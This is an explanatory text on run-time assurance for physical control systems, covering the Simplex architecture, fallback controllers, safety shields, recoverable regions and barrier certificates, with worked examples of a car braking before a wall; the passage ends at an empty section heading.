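# Controllers that decline to act when they cannot verify safety

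## What it means for a controller to decline to act

A controller is whatever chooses the commands for a physical system, such as a pilot moving a stick, a thermostat, or a program that sets the brake pressure in a car. The controllers that perform best are often the hardest to check, because they are large programs, neural networks, or people who may tire or faint. Engineers therefore sometimes place a safeguard between such a controller and the machine. The safeguard passes a command on if it can verify that the command is safe. Otherwise it withholds the command, and the machine does something simpler, such as braking, levelling its wings, or calling for a human.

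Engineers in many fields have developed this arrangement independently, so it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists safety filtering, sandboxing, conflict resolution and emergency braking among them. The main advantage is that the safeguard is easier to verify than the controller it monitors. In commercial aviation, a manufacturer has to show strict safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and often cannot produce that kind of evidence for a neural network. A safeguard is simpler to analyse because it has no performance goals, and engineers need not repeat the analysis after each controller update.

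This can go wrong in two obvious ways. A safeguard that steps in too often makes the machine useless, or annoys its operators until they switch the safeguard off. One that misjudges which situations are uncertain may give no protection in the cases engineers built it for.

### The parts of the design

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The control input is the command the machine receives at that moment. The hardware limits this input; a car's brakes, for example, have a maximum force.

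The primary controller is the capable but unverified controller, human or machine, that normally acts. At each step it proposes an input, u_des (the "desired" input). The monitor is the component that decides whether the proposal may go through. If it may not, the fallback controller, a simpler controller held in reserve, supplies its own input, u_b. The input that reaches the machine is then

u = u_des if the monitor passes it, and u = u_b otherwise.

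Control engineers call this plain switch the Simplex architecture. The monitor might run ten times a second. Each time, it computes the next state from the current state and the proposed input, then checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the system applies the proposed input. If not, the fallback controller takes over at once from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier.

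The rule does not depend on how the primary controller works. The controller can be a fighter pilot, as with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. It can also be a racing driver, as in *Safety with Agency* (2025), or a neural network still in training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a typical monitor, which computes a safety margin for the state and the proposed action and switches to the fallback when the margin drops below a chosen threshold.

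Here, abstaining means withholding the primary controller's action and taking a default action instead. This differs from inaction because a machine in motion keeps moving while its controller abstains, and it always receives some input, even if that input is zero.

### Ways to withhold an action

The simplest default is to do nothing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023; MPC is model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step) gives an example where this works. A drone at rest on the ground stays there indefinitely with zero input, even if its position sensors have failed. But the same drone would fall if its motors were off fifty metres up, and a car at motorway speed with no foot on any pedal would keep rolling towards whatever is ahead.

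An aeroplane in flight cannot stop as a car can, but it can fly in a circle. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) bases its safety argument on such periodic paths, which an aircraft can repeat indefinitely without hitting terrain. Hobbs and colleagues mention orbits that serve the same purpose for spacecraft. Doing nothing is therefore a safe default only if the system is already in a state or on a path it can safely maintain, and most of the work in designing a fallback is finding such a state or path and a way to reach it.

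A second option is a fixed recovery manoeuvre. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5g. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots know what to expect from it. But it is crude and would itself be hazardous in some circumstances, so the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid it to activate during landing or aerial refuelling. For automated cars, the manoeuvre usually ends in a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the vehicle must meet its safety constraints while reaching that state as well as once it is there.

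Stopping safely also leaves the job undone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot that is carrying a mug and cannot move into the area ahead because a person is there. Setting the mug down is a reasonable fallback if a suitable surface is within reach. Someone or something must then check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before the robot tries again.

The safeguard can also make the smallest change that is safe, rather than replace the proposed input u_des entirely. Among all inputs that satisfy the safety condition, it picks the one closest to u_des, usually by minimising the squared distance ‖u − u_des‖². If a driver presses the accelerator too hard, for example, the car accelerates less than the driver asked instead of suddenly braking fully. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to drive a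 swarm of small robots. A filter of this type keeps the robots from colliding while leaving each experiment as close as possible to what its author wrote. This method needs more computation and a mathematical description of which inputs are safe, and that description may not exist for complicated machines.

Finally, the system can hand the decision to a person. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's input, the car issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and grip the wheel, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time, so another fallback has to cover the delay. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which considers slower industrial and logistical decisions, uses the opposite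 order. The system first restricts the permitted actions, then reverts to a conservative policy, and requires human authorisation only if the risk stays high. The order seems to depend on whether the decision can wait, as it can when a shipment sits in a warehouse until a manager reads the alert.

### A car and a wall

Suppose that a car is driving straight at a wall 100 m away. It cannot steer, but it can brake at 5 m/s². This figure is realistic. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires automatic emergency braking systems to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and the lane-keeping regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that gentler braking cannot avoid.

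Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a) metres, which here is v²/10. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it needs 90 m and stops with 10 m to spare. At 33 m/s it needs 108.9 m and can no longer avoid the wall. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from that moment, the car hits it at about 9.4 m/s. The highest speed from which the car can stop within 100 m is √1000, or roughly 31.6 m/s.

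The constraint set and the safe set are easy to confuse. The constraint set contains all states in which no safety rule is currently being broken. For the car, the rule is "do not hit the wall", so the set includes every state with a distance of zero or more, whatever the speed. The safe set contains the states from which the system can keep the constraints forever, given the limits of its controls. For the car, these are the states with a distance of at least v²/10. The car at 33 m/s is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. If it kept rolling at that speed, it would stay in the constraint set for another three seconds, and a monitor that checked only for contact would raise no alarm during that time.

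Robotics researchers call the states in between *Inevitable collision states*, after the paper that set out the concept. From such a state, the system will eventually hit something whatever it does. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h only two metres from a wall, and shows that the region of these states grows with the square of the speed and almost disappears at walking pace.

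The safe set depends on the controls as well as the wall. If the brakes could deliver 8 m/s², the car at 33 m/s would need 68 m to stop and would be safe. If it could steer around the wall, still more states would be safe. LaValle also warns that in realistic cases there is no practical way to tell exactly which states are doomed. His example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with many corridors. If the plane cannot get out once it is inside, every state in the cave is doomed, and so is every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid going in.

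The safe set describes what the best possible controller could do, and the fallback controller is seldom that. The recoverable region is the part of the safe set from which the particular fallback controller in use keeps the constraints. Take the car at 30 m/s again, 100 m from the wall. It is in the safe set. But suppose that the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², to spare the passengers. It then needs 150 m. Or suppose that it brakes at the full 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car covers 15 m before the brakes bite and needs 105 m in all. In both cases the state is safe in principle and this fallback still puts the car into the wall. (Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for any region that some given controller can hold and "viability kernel" for the largest one. The two need separate names because a monitor that checks the larger region will rely on a fallback that cannot deliver.)

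A safety guarantee can hold even with a weak fallback. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) contains a theorem that holds for any fallback, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed. The gentle brake at 3 m/s² is adequate if the monitor triggers it 150 m out, although the primary controller then loses control of the car 60 m earlier than it would with the stronger brake. The guarantee depends mainly on accurate prediction, and much of the experimental work on these systems tests how accurate the monitor's predictions are. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for simulated robots that act on camera images and written instructions, similarly concludes that whether a situation is recoverable depends not only on the robot's state but also on the recovery controller, the time left and how the robot executes commands.

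No guarantee applies outside the safe set, but the controller's actions still matter. The car that brakes from 33 m/s hits the wall with about 8 per cent of the kinetic energy it would have had without braking.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can allow an action it should have stopped, which is a missed detection, or stop a safe action, which is a false alarm.

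The car shows why reducing one error tends to increase the other. At 30 m/s, the brakes must come on no later than 90 m from the wall. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m in either direction, a monitor that triggers at a reading of 95 m will never brake late, but it may brake at a true distance of 100 m, which is earlier than necessary. A monitor that triggers at a reading of 85 m will never brake early, but it may brake only 80 m from the wall, in which case the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. Any trigger in between allows some of each error. Reducing both requires better information. With a sensor accurate to 1 m, for example, the monitor could trigger at 91 m and almost eliminate both errors.

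How far ahead the monitor predicts involves a similar trade-off. In a driving benchmark, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a monitor with very short look-ahead reacted too late to developing problems. But on fault-free runs, increasing the look-ahead from one step to two raised the rate of wrongly rejected actions from 0.01 to 0.02, and mission success fell from 0.83 to 0.67. These figures come from one benchmark, though the direction of the changes is what one would expect.

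Braking ten metres early for a real wall does almost no harm. False alarms are more harmful when there is no wall, and whether they are worse than missed detections depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a lift with a fighter aircraft. A lift door that fails to detect a person in the way may injure them, while one that reopens unnecessarily will at worst make somebody take the stairs. For Auto GCAS, a missed detection can kill the pilot, yet its designers also had to keep false alarms extremely rare. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and every dangerous dive after that would be a missed detection. Because people respond to false alarms, the two errors affect each other even after the threshold is set.

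Regulators of emergency braking have the same worry, but they weigh false braking against late braking differently. Under the 2020 text of the United Nations regulation, false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. The regulation also allows some late braking. A passenger car closing on a stationary one at 60 km/h may still strike it at up to 35 km/h. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), is stricter. From September 2029 a new car must avoid all contact with a stopped vehicle in tests at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. The standard also limits false alarms, using a test with a harmless steel plate like those that cover roadworks. A carmaker cannot pass both kinds of test just by changing a threshold and will need good sensing, good brakes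 or both.

An alarm can also be correct but come too late to help. A monitor that predicts a collision at 33 m/s and 100 m from the wall is right, but by then nothing can prevent the crash. *RESCUE* therefore argues for judging a monitor together with its intervention, by whether the alarm comes while effective action is still possible.

### What proofs, experiments and service records can show

A proof that the car is safe at 30 m/s holds for every car that brakes at 5 m/s² or better. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car needs 112.5 m to stop, and the proof no longer applies. An experiment can put a real car on a real surface, but its result holds only for the conditions tested. The tests in the US standard take place on dry, even pavement without rain or fog, and the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, acknowledges in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency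 Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that real roads vary in ways such tests cannot efficiently cover. A service record includes rain, fog and things nobody thought to test, but it has no control group. When a fallback stops a car and no crash follows, nobody can run the same trip again without the fallback to find out whether the car would have crashed.

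## Proofs that handing over to a fallback keeps a system safe

The safety proof behind most of these designs takes only a few lines. Engineers arrived at it in the 1990s while working on a different problem, how to change a factory's software without stopping the factory. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a company whose research department had developed a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager did not want to adopt it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to change that code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

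Critical installations often ran the same software on several computers and used whatever output the majority agreed on. This protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the system still uses the old software's output when the two versions disagree, however good the new software is. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

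Sha and colleagues instead proposed the Simplex architecture, in which the new software is the primary controller and the old, trusted software is the fallback. The two need not agree. In a demonstration, a computer balanced a pendulum upright while the audience was invited to rewrite the running control software, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that the changes could improve the control but never make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a vapour-deposition process standard in chip manufacturing.

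In 2001 Sha generalised the upgrade method into a principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Foo's summary, in a presentation also called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more than having several different versions of a program. Engineers had long hoped that several versions would be more reliable than one, but Sha argued that splitting the development effort among them can make a system either more or less reliable.

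Sha illustrates the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow and simple, but cannot verify a much faster program. They can still use the fast one. They let it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, check in a single pass that the result is in order, and set a timer. If the result is wrong or late, they run bubble sort instead. The final output is then always correct, no matter what does the fast sorting, even a person working by hand.

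Control is harder because half a second of a car's acceleration cannot be undone, whereas a wrong list can be thrown away. It may also be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore requires only that a command lead to a state that the simple controller can still handle. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the 747, and the normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits that this older controller can handle.

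### The induction

Let the recoverable region R be a set of states that break no safety rule and from which the fallback controller keeps the system in R. The monitor checks the primary controller's command at regular intervals and passes it only if every state the system could reach up to and including the next check is in R. Otherwise the fallback controller acts until the next check.

The claim is that a system that starts in R never leaves it. The proof is by induction on the checks:

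- At the first check the state is in R, by assumption.
- Suppose that the state is in R at some later check. If the monitor passes the command, the system stays in R until the next check, since that was the condition for passing it. If the monitor refuses, the fallback controller acts from a state in R, and by the second property the system again stays in R.

Either way, the state is in R at the next check, so the same argument applies again. Since no state in R breaks a rule, the system never breaks one.

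This proof assumes only that the primary controller issues commands, which the monitor passes or refuses. Those two cases cover every command the controller could propose, so the proof holds whether the controller is excellent, broken or malicious. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe.

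### The car and the wall, checked twice a second

The car from the earlier example brakes at 5 m/s² and needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. R contains every state in which the car is at least that far from the wall. The car starts 130 m from the wall at 30 m/s. The monitor checks every 0.5 s, and each time the driver proposes to coast at constant speed.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left after coasting 0.5 s (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Result of the check |
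|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 130.0 | 30.0 | 115.0 | 90.0 | coast |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | coast |
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 | brake |
| 1.5 | 85.6 | 27.5 | 71.9 | 75.6 | brake |
| 2.0 | 72.5 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 | brake |
| 2.5 | 60.6 | 22.5 | 49.4 | 50.6 | brake |
| 3.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | coast |
| 3.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | brake |

At 100 m the car is still in R, with 10 m to spare, because it needs 90 m to stop. But if it coasts for the half second until the next check, it will be 85 m from the wall and too close to stop, so the monitor must brake now. Full braking keeps the 10 m of slack while the car slows. At 20 m/s that slack is just enough for another half second of coasting, and the driver uses it. From then on the monitor brakes at every check, and the car stops with its bumper touching the wall. This counts as safe under the rule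 "distance of zero or more", which is a good reason to add a buffer to the rule.

Checking more often makes the monitor less intrusive. A car at 30 m/s must be at least 105 m away to coast if the monitor checks every 0.5 s, but 93 m is enough if it checks every 0.1 s.

The monitor also needs the driver's proposed action as an input. Suppose the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². In half a second of full throttle from 30 m/s, it covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s, so it must start at least 114.6 m away to be able to stop in time. At 110 m, a monitor that reads the accelerator pedal can let the driver coast, but one that measures only position and speed has to allow for full throttle and must brake.

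### Storing the region or simulating the fallback

The car's monitor has a formula for R, but most machines have no such formula. Engineers can instead compute a region in advance and store it, so that the monitor only looks up whether a state lies inside. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback controller from that state and check the result.

Checking against a stored region takes little computation. But computing the region beforehand can be intractable for a machine whose state consists of many numbers, and the methods that do finish often find a region much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues regard simulation as more practical for complex systems, because it has to follow only one manoeuvre from one state. Simulation also adapts better to change. If the road gets wet, the monitor can replace 5 m/s² with 4 m/s² in the simulation, while a stored region would need recomputing.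 Auto GCAS simulates its pull-up and compares the projected path with a profile of the terrain.

A simulation has to stop somewhere, though, and it can miss a collision that happens later. Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall at 30 m/s, and the monitor simulates three seconds of braking. At the end the simulated car is still 12.5 m from the wall, but it is moving at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. The simulation proves safety only if it ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe for ever under the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call a collection of such states, for example all those in which the car stands still, a backup set. There is therefore no sharp line between the two methods, since a larger backup set, stored in advance, allows a shorter simulation. Shorter simulations are also less affected by noise and modelling errors.

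Strictly speaking, the check proves nothing about the time between samples. If a simulation computes the position of a drone flying at 30 m/s every half second, the points are 15 m apart, and a thin wall could fit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the check good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest shorter time steps or an extra margin where it is not.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, combine the methods by letting the stored region grow during operation. In their toy example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the primary controller is designed to keep x as high as possible. They verify only the region from −1 to 2 in advance. When the primary controller proposes a step to 4, the monitor verifies that the fallback would be safe from there and adds the new states to the region. At 6 the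 fallback would fail because of a flaw in its rules, so the program searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and finds that "down, down" works. After another repair, the region runs from −1 to 8. The induction holds throughout because each extension preserves both properties of R. Carrying out these proofs requires enough onboard computing power. Without it, the fallback takes over for the moment, and engineers can add the proof later.

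### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

So far we have assumed that the fallback controller can be trusted. Maderbacher and colleagues object that the original papers on Simplex, and many recent ones, also assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. They call these assumptions very strong, because verifying that a fallback stays safe indefinitely is often the hardest part of the job.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control), found a way to do without it. Their monitor always holds a complete plan in memory, and it has checked that the plan is "permanently safe". This means that the system breaks no rule while it carries out the commands one by one and then repeats the last command for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows. At each step:

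1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller produces a plan that begins with that command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The monitor checks the plan. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the plan in memory. If not, the old plan stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan is now in memory, and the monitor deletes that command from the plan.

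Suppose the car is 110 m from the wall at 30 m/s and the driver proposes to coast. The fallback plan is to coast for half a second, then brake fully until stopped. This needs 15 + 90 = 105 m, so the monitor accepts it and the car coasts. Half a second later the car is 95 m away and the driver proposes to coast again. The new plan would also need 105 m, so the monitor rejects it. The car then follows the rest of the old plan, braking fully, and stops 5 m from the wall.

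Suppose the fallback program crashes just after producing its first plan, or starts producing plans that drive the car into the wall. The car still stops, because the plan in memory does not depend on the program that wrote it. The induction is the same as before, with "the plan in memory is permanently safe from the present state" in place of "the state is in R". At each step, the controller either follows the safe plan in memory or replaces it with another safe plan.

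A monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem, but the car would carry out its initial plan, stop, and never move again. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the primary controller keeps control throughout. It requires every command from the primary controller to leave some safe plan available, the fallback to find a safe plan beginning with that command whenever one exists, and the monitor to recognise every safe plan. Probably no real fallback or monitor meets these conditions exactly. Safety depends on the monitor never accepting a bad plan, while avoiding needless intervention depends on all three components performing well.

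They tested the design in a simulation of fifteen F-16s, controlled by neural networks, that had to cross a circle. Two of the aircraft collided without the monitor, but with it all fifteen stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and crossed in a pattern that looked like a roundabout.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a similar design from machine learning. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, usually with no safety guarantee. In model predictive shielding, the monitor computes the next state under the learned controller and simulates the fallback from there. The learned controller may act if the fallback reaches a state known to be safe within a fixed number of steps without breaking a rule. If the steps or the computing time run out first, the monitor treats the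 state as unrecoverable and the fallback acts.

Bastani divides the fallback into a recovery controller, which brings a running robot to a standstill, and an equilibrium controller, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof. The recovery controller can be a neural network, since the monitor checks each of its manoeuvres by simulation before relying on it. Some systems, such as an upright pole, stay at rest only until something nudges them. For these, the equilibrium controller makes constant small corrections, and the proof covers a small region around the upright position.

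Bastani tested the shield on a cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. The controller was trained on runs of 200 steps and then run for 1,000. All the states it passed through were safe with the shield, compared with almost none without it. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the proof for the equilibrium controller requires polynomial equations of motion. The equations for the cart and pole are not polynomial, so Bastani used a close polynomial approximation. Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not hold in such cases, but argues that the approximation is accurate enough in practice.

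### Shields in a finite model

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can work out in advance which actions to forbid in each state. Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to learning controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), and people now often call any monitor that overrides a learned controller a "shield".

A crude version of the car shows how the calculation works. The road is divided into cells, and the car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car slows down by one, keeps its speed or speeds up by one, and then moves at its new speed. A program lists all states in which the car has not hit the wall. It then deletes every state in which every available action leads to a crash or an already deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first round deletes three states: speed 2 with no free cells ahead,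 and speed 3 with none or one. The second deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because even if the car slows to speed 2, it ends up with no free cells. The third round deletes nothing, so the program stops.

The shield then blocks any action that leads to a crash or a deleted state. At speed 2 with three free cells, it blocks speeding up but lets the learner choose between coasting and slowing down. The induction still works because every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state. The remaining states form the whole safe set of the model, rather than the recoverable region of one controller, because the method doesn't depend on a particular fallback. If something else on the road can move, such as a pedestrian, the program treats it as an opponent in a game and keeps a state only if the car has an action that works against every move the opponent could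 make. This is why Maderbacher and colleagues describe calculating shields as a matter of model checking (the exhaustive search of a model's states) and game theory.

The difficulty is that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable can take 100 values, two variables give 10,000 possible states and six give a trillion. Bastani gives this growth as the main reason to check at run time instead. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that replace a continuous system with a finite one, and adds that the approximation error can be large. The guarantee applies to the cells of the finite system, but a real car's state usually lies between them.

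### Giving control back

After the fallback takes over, an unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the primary controller's command passes a check. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS stays latched for a short time, until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Other systems stay latched until a person has looked at the problem and reset the computer.

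The proof holds for both unlatched monitors, which hand back control only after the usual check, and latched monitors, which keep using a fallback that can hold the system in R indefinitely. Bastani's monitor is unlatched, so a running robot that has to slow down briefly does not have to stop completely. Mehmood and colleagues also let the primary controller resume as soon as it produces a safe plan.

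Unlatched switching can make the machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a car must not exceed 30 m/s. Its driver holds the accelerator down, which gives 2 m/s² of acceleration, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². When the car reaches 30 m/s, the monitor switches to the fallback for half a second and the speed drops to 27.5 m/s. The driver gets control back and reaches 29.5 m/s a second later. Another half second of acceleration would take the car over the limit, so the monitor switches to the fallback again. The car stays within the limit, but it brakes hard about every two seconds for as long as the driver holds the accelerator down. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interruptions to onboard equipment and unhappy passengers among the results of chattering.

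One remedy for frequent switching is for the fallback to return control at a different threshold from the one at which it takes over. If the brakes stay on until the car slows to 25 m/s, the car brakes for one second and the driver then takes two and a half seconds to get back to 30. The system switches less often, but the car travels more slowly. Another remedy is to blend the two commands as the system nears the edge of the region. Filters that make the smallest safe change to a command avoid the problem altogether.

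Latching seems better when an intervention suggests that something has broken. A primary controller with a failed processor may occasionally send an acceptable command by chance, and an unlatched monitor would give it control each time.

### What the proofs assume

The induction is valid, so if a system with this design breaks a safety rule, at least one of the proof's five assumptions was false. The example for each assumption below has a car travelling at 30 m/s. In all but the last, the car's sensors measure 105 m to the wall, the shortest distance at which the monitor lets it coast for half a second. If all the assumptions hold, the car then brakes from 90 m and just stops in time.

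- The model of the machine and its surroundings is correct. On the wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at 13.4 m/s. Engineers can use a model with a range of possible disturbances instead of a single prediction, but the proof then assumes that the real disturbances stay within that range. The safety rules are part of the model too. A monitor whose rules mention only the wall will brake hard in front of a lorry that is following too closely.
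- The estimate of the present state is correct. If the sensor reads 105 m when the true distance is 100 m, the car hits the wall at 7.1 m/s. Bastani assumes accurate perception outright. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, notes that the original pendulum system could not have coped with a faulty sensor. For a fleet of laboratory cars that kept colliding, Crenshaw had the vision system report how confident it was of each car's position, and a car stopped if its position was too uncertain. That helps only as far as the reported confidence is itself correct.
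- The check finishes on time. If the monitor misses one check and the car coasts for another half second, it hits the wall at 12.2 m/s. The usual protection is a deadline after which the fallback acts by default. Switching takes time as well. In the version of Simplex with three computers that watch one another, Sha and colleagues proved that a misbehaving computer loses control within two sampling periods of the moment its fault becomes detectable. With a period of half a second, the car covers 30 m in that time.
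- The fallback works when the monitor calls on it. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5, the car hits the wall at 19 m/s. Black-Box Simplex removes the need to trust the program that writes the plans, but the brakes must still carry out the plan in memory. The monitor has to work too, and faults in the primary controller must not spread to it or to the fallback. Sha makes this isolation a separate property to verify. The proof needs no knowledge of what the primary controller will propose, but it does need a barrier that stops that controller from overwriting the monitor's memory or using up its processor time.
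- The system starts in the recoverable region. If someone switches the monitor on when the car is already 80 m from the wall, braking at once is no longer enough. Black-Box Simplex needs a permanently safe plan in memory before the first step, and Bastani's proof requires the robot to begin in a state that the fallback can hold indefinitely. A parked car meets this condition easily. An aircraft whose monitor restarts in mid-flight may not.

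## How the region of safe states is calculated

The switching proof works for any region that contains no rule-breaking states and that the fallback controller never leaves, but engineers first have to find one. For the car, the formula for braking distance gives the region. For most machines, engineers have to search for it, and they usually find a region smaller than the true one. The fallback will take over unnecessarily in every safe state they miss. Including an unsafe state is worse, because the monitor will then pass commands that lead to a crash.

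### A weight on a spring

Hobbs and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. A weight slides on a table, held by a spring and slowed by friction. Let x₁ be its distance from the rest position in metres and x₂ its velocity in m/s. If nobody pushes the weight, it moves according to

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂

where the prime means "rate of change". Suppose that the primary controller may push the weight and that the fallback is to let go. The safety rule is that x₁ and x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square of side 2. Part of this square is already hopeless. At (0.9, 0.9), for example, the weight is moving outwards too fast for the spring to stop it, and it passes x₁ = 1 within 0.2 seconds.

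The oldest way to find a region that the system cannot leave is to look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V that is zero at the rest state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. Energy often behaves like this in machines with friction. If V never rises, a system that starts with V ≤ 1 can never reach a state with V > 1. Hobbs and colleagues use

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

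Its rate of change is 2.4x₁x₁′ + 0.2(x₁′x₂ + x₁x₂′) + 2.2x₂x₂′. Putting in the equations of motion gives

V′ = 2.4x₁x₂ + 0.2x₂² − 0.2x₁² − 0.2x₁x₂ − 2.2x₁x₂ − 2.2x₂² = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂².

The x₁x₂ terms cancel, and the remaining expression is never positive. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that extends to about ±0.92 in x₁ and ±0.96 in x₂, so it fits in the square. This proves, without simulation, that the ellipse is a recoverable region for this fallback.

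The ellipse does not cover the whole recoverable region. Its area is π/√(1.2 × 1.1 − 0.1²), or about 2.74, while the square's area is 4. This system is simple enough that we can also calculate the recoverable region directly. If we trace backwards the path that just touches x₁ = 1, it cuts off a sliver at one corner of the square, and the mirror-image path cuts off another. The weight escapes only if it starts in one of these slivers. Their combined area is about 0.24, so letting go is safe in about 3.76 of the 4. The ellipse therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the safe states.

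A larger cut-off for V would not solve this. The state (−1, 1) has V = 2.1 and is safe, because the weight is moving inwards. The doomed state (0.9, 0.9) has a lower V, about 2.0, so any cut-off high enough to include the safe state would also include the doomed one.

The function x₁² + x₂² gives a larger region. Its rate of change is −2x₂², which is also never positive, so the weight cannot leave the circle of radius 1. That circle has an area of 3.14, the largest of any ellipse that fits in the square. To get closer to 3.76, engineers need either a more complicated shape or a simulation. If the monitor uses the ellipse as its backup set and simulates letting go for 1.5 seconds, it will recognise every safe state in the square, because they all lead into the ellipse within that time.

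### Barrier certificates

A system that starts in the region stays safe as long as it never leaves, so V does not have to fall everywhere. If the region is the set of states where some function h is zero or more, then by Nagumo's theorem, under mild conditions, the system stays in the region exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

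h′ ≥ −σ(h),

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. Inside the region h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it gets close to zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used barrier certificates to keep voltages within limits in small local electricity networks. The primary controller was a neural network, and the fallback was a standard voltage controller. Their program starts with a Lyapunov ellipse that fits within the voltage limits, then stretches it step by step into shapes that no level set of the Lyapunov function could have.

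The program does this by sum-of-squares search. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but easy once it is written as a sum of squares. The V above, for instance, equals 1.2(x₁ + x₂/12)² + 1.09x₂² (rounded), so it cannot be negative. A computer can search for the coefficients of h together with the squares that prove its conditions. The equations of motion must be polynomials or convertible into them, as they were for these networks. The search can also miss a certificate that exists, because some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares.

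Damare and colleagues also implemented a method that trains a small neural network to serve as h. An optimisation program then checks the conditions exactly, and if it finds a state that violates them, training continues, taking that state into account. The guarantee comes from this check, so it holds even though h is a neural network.

The monitor also uses the certificate to decide when to switch. At each step, it predicts the value of h one control period ahead and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so near its operating limits that it could exceed them within the period. To avoid chattering, it returns control only when h is large enough to stay above zero for several periods at its current rate of change. This rule for returning control is a heuristic, and safety doesn't depend on it.

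### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

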